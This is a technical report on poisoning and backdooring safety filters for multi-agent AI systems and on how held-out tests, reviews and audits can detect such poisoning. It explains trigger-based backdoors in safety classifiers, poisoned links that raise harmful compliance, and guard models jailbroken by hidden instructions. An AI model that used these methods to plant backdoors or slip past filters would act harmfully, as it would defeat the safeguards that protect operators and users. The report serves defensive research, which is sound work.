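In the first month, the purchasing group handles 100 harmless orders that mention a certain competitor. A poisoned filter cuts the reader's links in 60 of them. All four agents discuss the competitor in the other 40 orders, but only the reader does in the blocked 60, because its message never reaches the others. The month's records contain 40 × 4 + 60 = 220 agent histories that mention the competitor, compared with 400 if the filter had been sound.

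The error in the second month depends on how the operator labels those records. If a separate judge reads each full episode, including the blocked message, it should label all 100 harmless. The next training set then has 220 harmless examples that mention the competitor, which counteract the poisoned ones. That is fewer than there should be, but the error will probably shrink. If the system deletes blocked messages before saving the record, only the 160 examples from the unblocked episodes are left to correct the error.

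An operator could save money by using the filter's own decisions as labels. In that case, 60 of the 100 episodes would enter the training set labeled as harmful, without the attacker supplying any of them. A new filter that relied only on the competitor's name would estimate a risk of 0.6 for every message that mentioned it. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block all 100 orders in the second month. If the first filter had blocked only 40, the estimate would be 0.4 and the second filter would let every order through. An error could therefore grow or disappear depending on whether the first filter blocked more or less than half of the orders. A real filter uses other features too, so the change would be less abrupt.

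The effect of a missed threat on retraining also depends on how the records are labeled. Suppose an attack with the order reference gets past the filter and spreads from the reader to the other three agents. If the judge detects the improper purchase, all four agents' records enter the next training set as unsafe, and retraining weakens the backdoor. If the operator instead treats everything the filter allowed as harmless, the attack adds four records wrongly labeled safe.

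FGLGuard's labels come from a separate judge, so it is closer to the self-correcting case, as long as the judge is right. BlindGuard uses no labels. If an operator trained it on traffic that the previous filter had allowed, the training set would include the threats that filter missed and exclude the messages it wrongly blocked.

Frequent cuts might also make the next filter less accurate overall. When Yu and colleagues retrained FGLGuard for each group size, its AUROC was 0.55 with three agents and between 0.69 and 0.78 with four to eight. They explain that three agents had barely one link between them, so the agent that gave the final answer was often isolated. If a system saves only the links that stayed open, a filter that cuts too many will produce records with the same problem.

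### What poisoning has done to other graph models

Researchers were planting backdoors in graph neural networks before anyone used such networks to guard AI agents. *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (2024) cites at least ten earlier papers on graph backdoors, including *Graph Backdoor* and *Link-Backdoor* (2022). *Link-Backdoor* describes an attack on link prediction, in which a model estimates whether two nodes have a link that the data doesn't show, such as whether two people know each other. When the trigger was present, the model gave the answer the attacker had chosen for the target link. The paper reports that the attack still worked against defences. The 2024 paper noted that there was still little research on defending graphs against backdoors.

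An edge-masking model that scores each link resembles a link prediction model. *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025) applies a backdoor to online recommendations, where the links connect users to products. The model scores a chosen product higher for a chosen user when the trigger is present, and its recommendations otherwise look normal. A similar backdoor in a link filter would open or close one channel without changing the rest of the mask.

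*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) tested attacks that make a model deny a real link and attacks that make it predict a false one. In sets of 20 attempts, attacks on real links succeeded significantly more often, yet the paper concludes that breaking a link is harder than creating one, which contradicts this result. Allowing the attacker more changes helped little against a single target link, but did considerably more harm when the aim was to reduce overall accuracy. If the difference in success rates carried over to edge-masking models, false blocks would be easier to cause than missed threats. The comparison is loose, however, because a link-prediction model estimates whether a link exists, while an edge-masking model decides whether an existing link is safe to use.

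Other work has attacked models that, like G-Safeguard, classify nodes. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) planted backdoors without changing any labels. It poisoned about 200 nodes in each of two graphs, which is 0.22% of the graph with 89,250 nodes and 0.12% of the one with 169,343, and reports a much higher success rate than competing attacks. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) considers models that, much like G-Safeguard, combine text features from a language model with a graph network. The attacker can change links or the text attached to nodes, and knows some of the labels but not the model's design.

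The measurements most relevant to BlindGuard come from fraud detection. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tests a detector that learns from accounts presumed to be legitimate. The experiment mixed fraud into both the training data and the calibration data used to set the detector's threshold. The table shows the results on two data sets for relational camouflage, the attack that contamination affected most.

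| Fraud in the data | XBlock: attacks caught | XBlock: false alarms | Reddit: attacks caught | Reddit: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 4.6% | 65.5% | 4.0% |
| Natural level (0.8% on XBlock, 1.9% on Reddit) | 85.6% | 4.3% | 63.5% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 68.2% | 3.4% | 70.0% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 39.0% | 2.7% | 66.0% | 5.0% |

On XBlock, 10% contamination halved the share of these attacks that the detector caught, yet its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Fraud in the calibration data probably raised the threshold, which would explain both the missed attacks and the drop in false alarms. The detector still caught every instance of three other attacks on XBlock. On Reddit, contamination made little difference, and the share caught stayed between 63.5% and 70.0% with no steady decline. The experiment used the fraud already in the data sets, repeated where necessary to reach the higher contamination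 levels. An attacker who chose the examples might do more damage.

Unlike this detector, an agent filter learns from many small graphs, one per episode. *DeNoise* (November 2025) studies detectors that also train on separate graphs. It describes itself as the first systematic study of how contaminated training sets affect the main unsupervised designs, so there is little earlier work.

### Why these results may not carry over

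Published attacks often assume more access than a supplier would have. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) notes that existing graph backdoors are specific to one task and often require access to the training data and labels. Many of these attacks also add nodes or links. A supplier who uploads brochures can't add an agent to the purchasing group or connect two agents that the designers kept apart, but someone who provides the training recordings could do both.

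The graphs also differ. A citation network is one large graph that changes slowly, and a poisoned node may still be there when the model makes its decision. Each agent episode produces a new small graph with new text, so an attacker who planted a backdoor would have to get the trigger into a later episode. *LoReTTA* (2025) attacks a model of changing graphs by adding or removing a limited number of links before training. To avoid notice, it gives new links plausible times and uses only nodes that have recently been active. But each of its graphs follows the same nodes over time, while a company may give its agents different roles and links for the next task.

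Small graphs could also be more vulnerable in some respects. An outer agent in the star receives messages only from the hub, so no other messages can dilute the hub's influence, whereas a node with hundreds of neighbours is less exposed to any one of them.

A defence that works on large graphs could do harm on graphs of agents. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) describes a defence that looks for corrupted labels partly by comparing each node with neighbours that have the same label. According to the paper, this signal becomes sparse when neighbouring nodes often have different labels. In a star with a malicious hub and four honest outer agents, every neighbour of the hub has the opposite label. A defence that relied only on the neighbours' labels would change the hub's correct label to harmless. In FGLGuard, all agents in an episode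 share a label, so a false label would match its neighbours and such a defence would miss it.

### Poisoned links that carry messages

Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) poisoned trained links between AI agents in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*. The agents exchange internal numerical representations instead of text, and each link is a small network that converts the sender's representations into input for the receiver. Unlike filters, these links can't block the messages they carry.

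Huzaifa and colleagues measured harmful compliance, meaning how far a group of agents fulfils harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over three arrangements of agents, the score was 27.9 with benignly trained links and 76.9 with links that an attacker had manipulated. In a separate test of poisoning, they added 212 harmful examples to 1,904 benign ones, a poisoning rate of 10%, and the average score rose to 58.2. They did not change the agents in any of these tests. The same agents averaged only 6.7 when they communicated in text, so even the benign links increased harmful compliance.

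The agents could still refuse. In the two-agent arrangement, the probability that an answer began with a refusal was 0.84 with text and 0.29 with the benignly trained link. When the researchers forced the answer to begin with a five-token refusal, harmful compliance fell from 31.1 to zero. The link had apparently made the receiver less likely to start refusing, which suggests why retraining the link alone might repair the system.

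The repair starts from the compromised link and runs for 300 steps, alternating between harmful requests and mathematics questions. At each step, the final agent writes several answers to the same query, usually eight, and each answer gets a reward. Training then changes the links to make answers with above-average rewards more likely. For harmful requests the reward is

*R* = ( *S* − *C* − *J* ) · *g*

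*J* is a judge model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how fully the answer complies. *C* is 0 if the answer begins with a common refusal phrase and 1 otherwise. *S* is the share of the answer's letters that are in the Latin alphabet, which discourages garbled text, and *g* reduces the reward for very short answers. For long answers in English, a refusal gets a reward of 1, full compliance gets −1, and an answer that opens with a refusal but then complies anyway gets 0.

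Rewarding refusals alone could produce a system that refuses everything. For mathematics questions, the reward is therefore

*R* = ( 3*U* + *S* ) · *g*

where *U* is 1 for a correct final answer, 0.3 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tried the repair on links damaged by poisoned training data, by training only on harmful answers, or by rewards for harmful compliance. The table shows average harmful compliance before and after the repair.

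| Arrangement | Poisoned data | Only harmful answers | Rewards for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 49.2 → 5.8 | 78.3 → 1.4 | 81.3 → 9.5 |
| Three agents in sequence | 55.9 → 6.4 | 67.0 → 1.2 | 53.6 → 11.4 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 69.6 → 1.5 | 81.6 → 3.1 | 95.9 → 2.5 |

The average over all nine cases fell from 70.3 to 4.8, and every repaired system complied less than the same system with benignly trained links. Repair had mixed effects on useful work. Average accuracy after repair was 67.4% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 67.2% for the benignly trained links, and 33.6% on difficult science questions, compared with 36.4%. Where the attacker had used rewards, repair reduced mathematics accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points in all three arrangements.

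The safety results may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the repair and the evaluation overlap. The harmful requests used for repair came from AdvBench, one of the four test collections, and the reward used the scorer from another, StrongREJECT, as its judge. Most of the improvement doesn't seem to depend on this overlap, since average compliance across the nine cases also fell on the other two collections, from 72.6 to 6.5 on HarmBench and from 69.0 to 3.6 on JailbreakBench. The useful-work tests covered only mathematics and science, so they wouldn't show whether the repaired groups had started to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

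A similar repair for an edge-masking model might reward masks that stop harmful actions but let the agents finish their work. AgentPrune already learns from task success by trial and error. The repair of message-carrying links had an advantage because training could trace an answer back through the receiver and measure how small changes in the link affected that answer. An allow-or-block decision doesn't change gradually, so an edge-masking model would probably need many more runs.

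Backdoors are harder to repair. The attacks in this study increased compliance with harmful requests in general, so ordinary harmful requests exposed the fault and could be used to repair it. If a filter failed only when a message contained a secret trigger, a repair set without that trigger might never expose the fault.

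## How far can held-out safety tests reveal poisoning?

A held-out test counts a trained filter's errors on labelled cases that were not used in its training. Most operators already run one before they deploy a filter, so it is the check for poisoning that takes the least extra work. Whether it reveals poisoning depends on the attacker's aim. General damage lowers the average score. Damage to a chosen group of messages shows clearly only if someone tests that group separately, and a backdoor shows only if a test case contains the trigger or something close to it.

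### What an average score shows

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, random wrong labels noticeably lowered the average score of some models but had little effect on others. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, normally got 90% of 2,000 handwritten digits right. It lost 2.4 percentage points when 5% of its training labels were wrong and about 7 points when 20% were. A random forest, which lets many decision trees vote, lost at most 0.75 points on the same digits, and a drop that small could be chance. A held-out test can't detect bad examples that do no damage, but missing the forest's small drop would have mattered little because the model still worked.

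Ordinary held-out tests can miss a backdoor because their examples don't contain the trigger. When a trigger was planted in 5% of the training pictures for a logistic regression digit classifier, the backdoor worked almost every time, yet the model classified one more clean digit correctly than the unpoisoned version did.

How much a clean result proves depends on the number of tests. If a filter fails on a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

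(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a filter blocks all 3,000 harmful messages in a test, the operator can put its miss rate below about 0.1%, but only for messages like those in the test. An attacker who poisoned the filter will later deliberately send different ones.

Independent test cases are also hard to get with groups of agents. The purchasing group has four links, so 3,000 link decisions come from only 750 episodes, and messages within an episode repeat each other's content. If the four decisions in an episode always succeed or fail together, the test has only 750 independent cases and the bound rises to 0.4%.

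### A damaged group inside a good average

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) measured errors on the group the attacker wants to harm separately from errors on everything else. With 126 poisoned training pictures, they produced a 74% error rate on one group within CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Accuracy on the other pictures stayed about the same.

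Suppose a poisoned link filter falsely blocks 98% of harmless messages that mention a certain competitor, the rate Huang and colleagues measured for law questions. If such messages make up 1% of harmless traffic and the filter's usual false-block rate is 5%, the overall rate rises to only about 5.9%. A random sample of 1,000 harmless messages would then contain about 59 false blocks instead of 50. A sound filter's count could easily fall between 36 and 64 by chance, so nobody would have reason to investigate. But on 100 harmless test messages that all mention the competitor, the poisoned filter would make about 98 false blocks, while a sound filter would make about five.

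An operator that resets the threshold after each retraining might not see even the one-point rise in false blocks. If the operator allows the filter to block at most 5% of harmless messages, the competitor's messages use up about a fifth of that allowance, and the operator raises the threshold until the total is back at 5%. The average false-block rate then looks normal, but the filter misses a few more threats elsewhere.

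Once the tester has picked the right group, severe damage takes very few tests to find. A sound filter with a 5% false-block rate would wrongly block three or more of five harmless messages about once in 860 tries, while the poisoned one would almost always do so. An operator could therefore check 200 groups with 1,000 messages. Detecting milder damage, such as a false-block rate of 10% instead of 5%, takes hundreds of messages per group.

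Choosing the groups is harder. Jagielski and colleagues grouped examples by known attributes and, separately, by clustering those that a neural network represented similarly. A tester could use clustering to find groups nobody has named, though no one seems to have tried this on a link filter. Grouping by subject alone would have missed one of Huang and colleagues' attacks, because their detector could block a question in one file format and allow the same question in another.

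A tester also cannot check a few groups and assume that the rest are fine. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups within one benchmark differed significantly in how vulnerable they were, even to the strongest known attacks.

### Triggers that random tests don't contain

Suppose a trigger appears in one input per million. The probability that 10,000 random tests include it at least once is

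1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 1%

A tester would need about three million reliably labelled tests to have a 95% chance of including the trigger phrase. Even then, the tester would probably see only a few errors, which would look like ordinary mistakes unless someone noticed that they shared the phrase.

The odds are worse for a backdoor that lets threats through. A test exposes it only if the trigger appears in a harmful message, because allowing a harmless one is correct. If harmful messages make up 1% of the test and the trigger is equally common in both kinds, only one test case in 100 million would expose the backdoor. Testers can improve these odds by using mostly harmful messages, but they still have to include the trigger.

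Testers can't rely on guessing the trigger phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> different five-word phrases. Without the trigger, a test can't distinguish a poisoned filter from a clean one if the two otherwise behave the same, as filters A and B did earlier on every message without the order reference.

A neural filter may respond to more than the exact trigger, which gives testers a better chance of finding a backdoor. Huang and colleagues planted one backdoor whose trigger was a request for help with an image generator. The classifier missed 98% of harmful queries when the request was reworded to name a different tool, even though that version never appeared in the training data. Another backdoor was based on a series of novels. The classifier missed 55% of jailbreaks that wove the theme into the text, but only 15% of those that just added characters'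 names. A tester who guessed the theme but tried only the names might have dismissed the result as a minor weakness.

Tests with known attacks can also miss poisoning. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a small number of mislabelled examples could install a backdoor in a safety classifier while its scores on fixed adversarial tests stayed close to normal. They caution that live red-teamers, who adjust their attacks as they learn what gets through, might have noticed a weakness that the fixed tests missed.

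### A proof that testing can fail

Choosing tests more cleverly won't always help. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests it on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. For a fee, the company tells a customer which insignificant digits of the loan amount to change so that the application carries a valid signature, and the classifier approves it.

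Their first theorem is that an attacker can add such a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training procedure. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers then has no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. "Efficient" means that the work doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that the attacker can alter the model itself and that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography relies on the existence of one-way functions, although nobody has proved it.

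The second theorem rules out efficient detection of a backdoor even when the tester has far more access, including the complete trained model and all the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fits a linear classifier to randomly generated features. The attacker follows the training procedure and uses the prescribed data, but tampers with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Newer encryption methods rely on similar assumptions.

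Both theorems apply when an operator buys a filter from a trainer it can't trust, but not when a supplier's only influence is a few brochures in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of them.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves part of that expectation. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs count as triggers, and the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training then has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, could learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't install a rule through poisoned labels if it is too hard to learn.

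Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. After training with 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models told triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. In the hard version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Neither side's models did better than guessing on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

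However, the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which a held-out test usually lacks. Kaneko points out that even full access to the model doesn't supply them. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who can choose the model's random numbers, edit its parameters or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. An operator that trains its own filter on text from outsiders may therefore not face a cryptographic lock, but it still has to find the trigger.

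### Test cases from the same corrupted source

Developers often collect one set of recordings and divide it at random into training and test sets. If someone has poisoned the recordings, both sets contain bad examples, and a filter that learns from them scores higher on the test.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 recordings contain an attack with the trigger and are falsely labeled "harmless". A random test set of 2,000 would include about 20 of these poisoned recordings. A sound filter that correctly classifies about 95% of the other 1,980 would block nearly all of the 20 attacks, but the test would count those blocks as errors, so the filter would score about 94%. A backdoored filter that was just as accurate on the other recordings would allow the 20 attacks and score about 95%. An operator choosing between the two by test score would pick the backdoored one.

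Huang and colleagues used a validation set with both poisoned and unpoisoned examples, and trained each classifier until it was at least 90% accurate on each of three types of jailbreak. The poisoned classifiers could meet that standard and still fail almost completely on their targets.

Contamination can also disable tools operators might use to investigate a bad result. Many defences compare suspect data or a suspect model with a small reference set that the defender believes is clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put a few poisoned images into the reference sets of five such defences.

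| Purpose of the defence | Bad pictures in the reference set | What they measured | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find poisoned pictures | 1 of 100 | Poisoned pictures caught | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| Recognise backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Remove a backdoor (Neural Cleanse) | 30 of 1,000 | Backdoor success afterwards | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| Remove a backdoor (I-BAU) | 8 of 1,000 | Backdoor success afterwards | 12.6% | 81.8% |
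| Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

According to the paper's summary, performance deteriorates dramatically with less than 1% contamination, and *SAGE* (2026) repeats this claim for all five defences. The table supports it only for I-BAU, because the first two tests used exactly 1% and the other two used 3% and 20%. Still, poisoning 1% of the pictures was enough to make the first defence useless.

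People can help by inspecting the examples, but this works better against some attacks than others. Zeng and colleagues found that inspectors were good at spotting pictures with changed labels, though they still missed many. When an attack altered the pictures slightly and left the labels correct, inspectors did little better than picking at random.

Accidental errors in the test labels also limit what a test can prove. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. At that rate, a perfect filter would appear to fail on about 99 of 3,000 cases. The operator couldn't establish a failure rate below 0.1% until someone had checked every apparent failure. Comparisons between filters may be less affected, since correcting the labels didn't change how the models ranked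 in that study.

### Low scores without an attacker

A filter can also fail a test when nobody has tampered with its training data, as G-Safeguard did when Yu and colleagues tested it on a new kind of conversation.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly available filters for chatbots. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly judged 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that some filters may have been trained on the public prompts, in which case those prompts weren't a held-out test.

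The two sets of prompts differed in other ways. Many of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as research or business, a style the filters may rarely have seen. By the paper's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A filter that misses many threats but seldom blocks harmless requests would score better on the public set simply because a larger share of its prompts are harmless. An operator should therefore compare the rates of false blocks and missed threats separately before interpreting a drop in accuracy.

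Testing a filter on both old and new cases can help explain why it is failing. If it still does well on the kind of work it was trained for but badly on new work, a change of domain is a likelier cause than general poisoning, which should hurt both. But an attacker who targeted the new work would produce the same pattern, so the operator would also need to compare the filter with one trained on trusted data.

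### A test set for an edge mask

Nobody appears to have published a test set designed to find poisoning in an edge-masking model. The design proposed below has some support from experiments on other filters, but there is no direct evidence that it works on links between agents.

The test labels should come from people who see neither the filter's decision nor the label from the judge model that helped train the filter. For each link, two people would read the message, look at the receiver's job and decide whether the message should pass. A third would settle disagreements. In staged attacks, a program can sometimes assign the label instead by checking whether the forbidden order went out.

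Labels made this way can reveal errors that the filter learned from its judge, which a test labelled by the same judge would count as correct, but they don't show how the filter handles messages missing from the test set. It's also unclear how well people would agree on the labels. Young's annotators reached a kappa of 0.89 on the 145 new prompts, but a single prompt is easier to judge than a message in the middle of a long exchange between agents.

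The test should report errors separately for each link and include the most cases on the links that could do the most harm. In the purchasing group, the link from the analyst to the buyer matters most, because the buyer can spend money. Even if the filter blocks all 100 harmful test messages on that link, its true miss rate could be as high as 3%. The operator might therefore want 3,000 cases there and accept 100 on the link from the reader to the writer. It wouldn't be enough to generate 3,000 variations on a few attacks, since variations of one attack tend to succeed or fail together.

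A graph model's score for one agent depends on what its neighbours write, so tests need to vary which agent writes the attack and which mentions the suspicious feature. In the five-agent star, an order reference let an attack through when the hub mentioned it, but not when an outer agent mentioned it and the hub wrote the attack. Covering all 25 combinations of the two positions, with 20 conversations for each, would take 500 conversations per feature. These tests can reveal a filter that fails for one role or position in the graph, but not a failure tied to a topic or phrase that the tester didn't include.

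Pairs of cases that differ in one irrelevant feature are better suited to finding such failures. The tester takes a recorded episode, replaces one supplier's name with another's throughout, and runs the filter on both versions. The masks should match. These tests take little work to produce because the tester doesn't need to know which mask is correct, only that the name shouldn't matter. Other useful changes include adding an order reference, removing a slogan or converting a table to a different file format. That last change would have exposed the jailbreak classifiers that Huang and colleagues poisoned to react to a format.

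Smaller differences call for a statistical check. Young compared filters with McNemar's test, which also suits paired messages because it ignores the pairs in which both decisions agree:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the filter blocks only the version naming supplier A in 18 and only the version naming supplier B in 4. Then χ² = (18 − 4)² / (18 + 4) = 8.9. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty. A tester who checks 50 features should expect two or three such values by chance, and so needs a stricter limit of about 10.8. Because 8.9 is below that limit, the tester would need more pairs to tell whether the supplier's name matters.

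Paired cases can reveal damage to a chosen group, and even a backdoor if one of the changes adds its trigger. They don't test features that nobody thought to change. They can also raise false alarms when the filter has a good reason to treat two suppliers' names differently, for example because the company has banned one of the suppliers for fraud.

After each retraining, the operator should run the old and new filters on the same stored conversations and have someone read every case where the decision changed. Suppose retraining corrects the decision on 60 of 10,000 conversations and introduces errors on 40 others. Accuracy rises by 0.2 points, and McNemar's test gives 20² / 100 = 4, a statistically significant improvement. But if 30 of the 40 new errors are false blocks on messages about the same competitor, a person reading them would probably notice the pattern.

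This review can uncover damage to a group that nobody thought to test, as long as the stored conversations include it. It could also expose a backdoor if the attacker has already tried out the trigger and the system kept the message. But it can't find errors that both filters make, so poisoning in the first training set would go unnoticed. It might also miss an attacker who changes only a few decisions at each retraining. Comparing every new version with the oldest one the operator still trusts would make slow changes easier to see.

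Some decisions will change even without poisoning, because training involves random choices. The operator could retrain the old filter on its old data a few times to learn how many changes to expect. A count far above that would justify investigation, although a small, targeted attack might not raise the count at all.

All of these checks use recorded conversations, but a mask in use changes what the agents write next. The operator therefore also needs live runs that record how often the agents finish their work and how often a forbidden action gets through. Live runs can show that a false block in the first round ruined the comparison of offers in the third. However, they are an imprecise way to find the cause of a failure, because the agents' answers vary from run to run even when the mask stays the same.

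## What can audits of the training data and the trained model find?

An audit examines the training examples or the trained model directly, so it depends less than a held-out test does on happening to include the trigger. An operator that trains its own link filter can audit both, but one that buys a filter usually gets only the model, which rules out several of the methods below.

### Who added this example?

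The simplest check uses a record of where each example came from. For a link filter, this could include each recording's date, the outside documents the agents read, the person or model that set the label, and every later change. An auditor could then list all labels changed from harmful to harmless, or compare how often each supplier's documents appear in recordings labelled harmless.

Such records seem best suited to catching an insider. Bowers and colleagues studied an insider who can edit the training data of a classifier that guards a chatbot. They suggest that poisoning the data may be easier to hide than tampering with the surrounding software, partly because training data often has no standard review process. They recommend restricting access to the data and leave two other checks for future work: an automated review of the entire data set, and a review of each change before it takes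 effect, like the code reviews that software teams do.

Records of origin are less useful against a malicious supplier, because its brochure did come from the supplier and the judge model labelled the conversation in the usual way. The records would help mainly after the operator has caught one malicious brochure and wants to find everything else from the same source.

### Reading a thousand examples

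Bowers and colleagues needed about 32 poisoned examples to install their backdoor, whether the training set had roughly 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. Each was a harmful query with a fake debugging command and a password in front of it, labelled harmless. If a developer reads 1,000 of 33,000 examples at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the 32 is

1 − (1 − 1,000 / 33,000)<sup>32</sup> ≈ 63%

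Raising that to 95% would take about 2,950 examples.

The developer also has to recognise a poisoned example when they see it. If they do so only half the time, the chance of catching one falls to 39%, and if they do so one time in ten, it falls to 9%. Almost anyone would wonder about a debugging command with a password in it, but an order reference in a purchasing message would attract no attention.

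Some ways of hiding a backdoor from testers make it easier to find by reviewing the training data. Bowers and colleagues tried adding correctly labelled attacks with slightly altered passwords, so that the classifier would learn to ignore everything except the exact trigger. The backdoor then required 256 poisoned examples, and a random review of 1,000 training examples would almost certainly include several. But adding ordinary prompt injections with correct labels instead often kept the classifier robust too, and 32 poisoned examples were still enough to create the backdoor.

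### A second opinion on every label

A second judge model can relabel the whole training set, and it doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. The two judges that Yu and colleagues compared may have disagreed on roughly 30% of episodes. At that rate, a set of 33,000 examples would produce about 9,900 disputed labels. If the set contained 32 poisoned examples and the second judge disputed all of them, a person who read 1,000 disputed examples at random would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one that was poisoned.

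Text that fools a safety filter may also fool a model that audits the training data. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), four guard models reviewed poisoned training data for AI agents. On data from web tasks, the best one flagged 69.3% of the poisoned samples and no benign ones. Two others flagged nothing, because instructions hidden in the samples effectively jailbroke them. Filtering with the best guard would still have left about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples (the paper reports 372), and the attack had some success with 225.

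Relabelling also can't find a poisoned example whose label is correct. To plant a backdoor in their jailbreak detector, Huang and colleagues choose a trigger phrase that occurs in some harmless texts, delete it from copies of those texts, and put what is left into training examples of jailbreaks. The detector learns that such text goes with jailbreaks unless the phrase is present, so adding the phrase to a real jailbreak makes it look harmless. The phrase never appears in a poisoned example, and if the altered examples still contain real jailbreaks, their labels are correct. An auditor might still notice passages that occur in both classes with the same few words missing from the jailbreak versions.

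Searching for repeated text would work better against the trigger used by Bowers and colleagues, a password that occurs 32 times, always under the label "harmless". In recordings of agents, such a search would also find many repeats that aren't part of an attack, because agents quote each other and FGLGuard labels whole episodes. Counting the episodes that contain a text, instead of the messages, would remove most of these repeats. Searches for outliers suit cruder attacks, such as the 90,000-word emails that poisoned SpamBayes.

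In the worst case, reading the training data doesn't help at all. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave chat models a hidden bias in favour of a chosen person, country or religion. The attack survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the training data, including a judge that was told exactly how the attack worked. But in most of their experiments every training example was poisoned, and the attack's strength depended on the poisoned share, so a supplier who contributes only a few brochures couldn't easily copy it.

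### Unusual structure inside the model

Three families of detection method use the trained model to find what a reader would miss.

| Method | Starting point | Access needed | Trusted clean data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | The full training set | The training data and the model's internal representations | None to rank the examples, though some helps in setting a cut-off |
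| Influence tracing | A decision known to be wrong | The training data and the model's parameters, ideally with copies saved during training | Only the right answer for that decision |
| Trigger reconstruction | A wrong response to look for | The model, and for some searches its parameters | Ordinary inputs without the trigger, and preferably clean models for comparison |

The spectral signature method trains the filter on the suspect data and then takes all examples with the same label. For each example *i*, it records the internal representation *r*<sub>i</sub>, the list of numbers that a late layer of the model produces. It subtracts the average *μ*, finds the direction *v* in which the examples vary most, and gives each one the score

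( *v* · (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*) )²

The auditor removes or inspects the examples with the highest scores. The method assumes that poisoned examples differ from the rest in a common direction, and that this difference is the largest source of variation. Suppose a share *ε* of the examples with one label are poisoned, and all of these lie a distance *δ* from the others. The variance in that direction is then

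*σ*² + *ε*(1 − *ε*)*δ*²

where *σ*² is the variance among the clean examples. With *δ* = 10*σ* and *ε* = 2%, poisoning nearly triples the variance. But 32 poisoned examples among 16,500 labelled harmless raise it by only 19%. An ordinary difference, such as the one between purchasing conversations and mathematics problems, could easily be larger, and the method would then score the examples in the wrong direction.

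Activation clustering starts from the same representations. It compresses them to a few dimensions, then splits the examples with each label into two groups by similarity. A group that is much smaller or tighter than the other is suspicious. The method goes wrong if clean examples also form a small, tight group, or if the poisoned examples are too few or too varied to form their own.

*RPP* (2026) compares clustering and spectral signatures on ten backdoor attacks. Against BadNets, a simple attack, clustering caught 97.8% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean ones, while spectral signatures caught 93.1% and wrongly flagged 5.6%. Against Narcissus, an attack that keeps the labels correct, clustering caught 9.3% and wrongly flagged 26.7%, while spectral signatures caught 12.1% and wrongly flagged 8.5%.

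At the BadNets rates, clustering would flag about 950 of 33,000 examples, including 31 of the 32 poisoned ones. A person could read that list in full. At the Narcissus rates, it would flag about 8,800 examples, including only three of the 32 poisoned ones, fewer than a random selection of that size would contain on average. Both calculations may be optimistic, since so few poisoned examples might not form a cluster at all.

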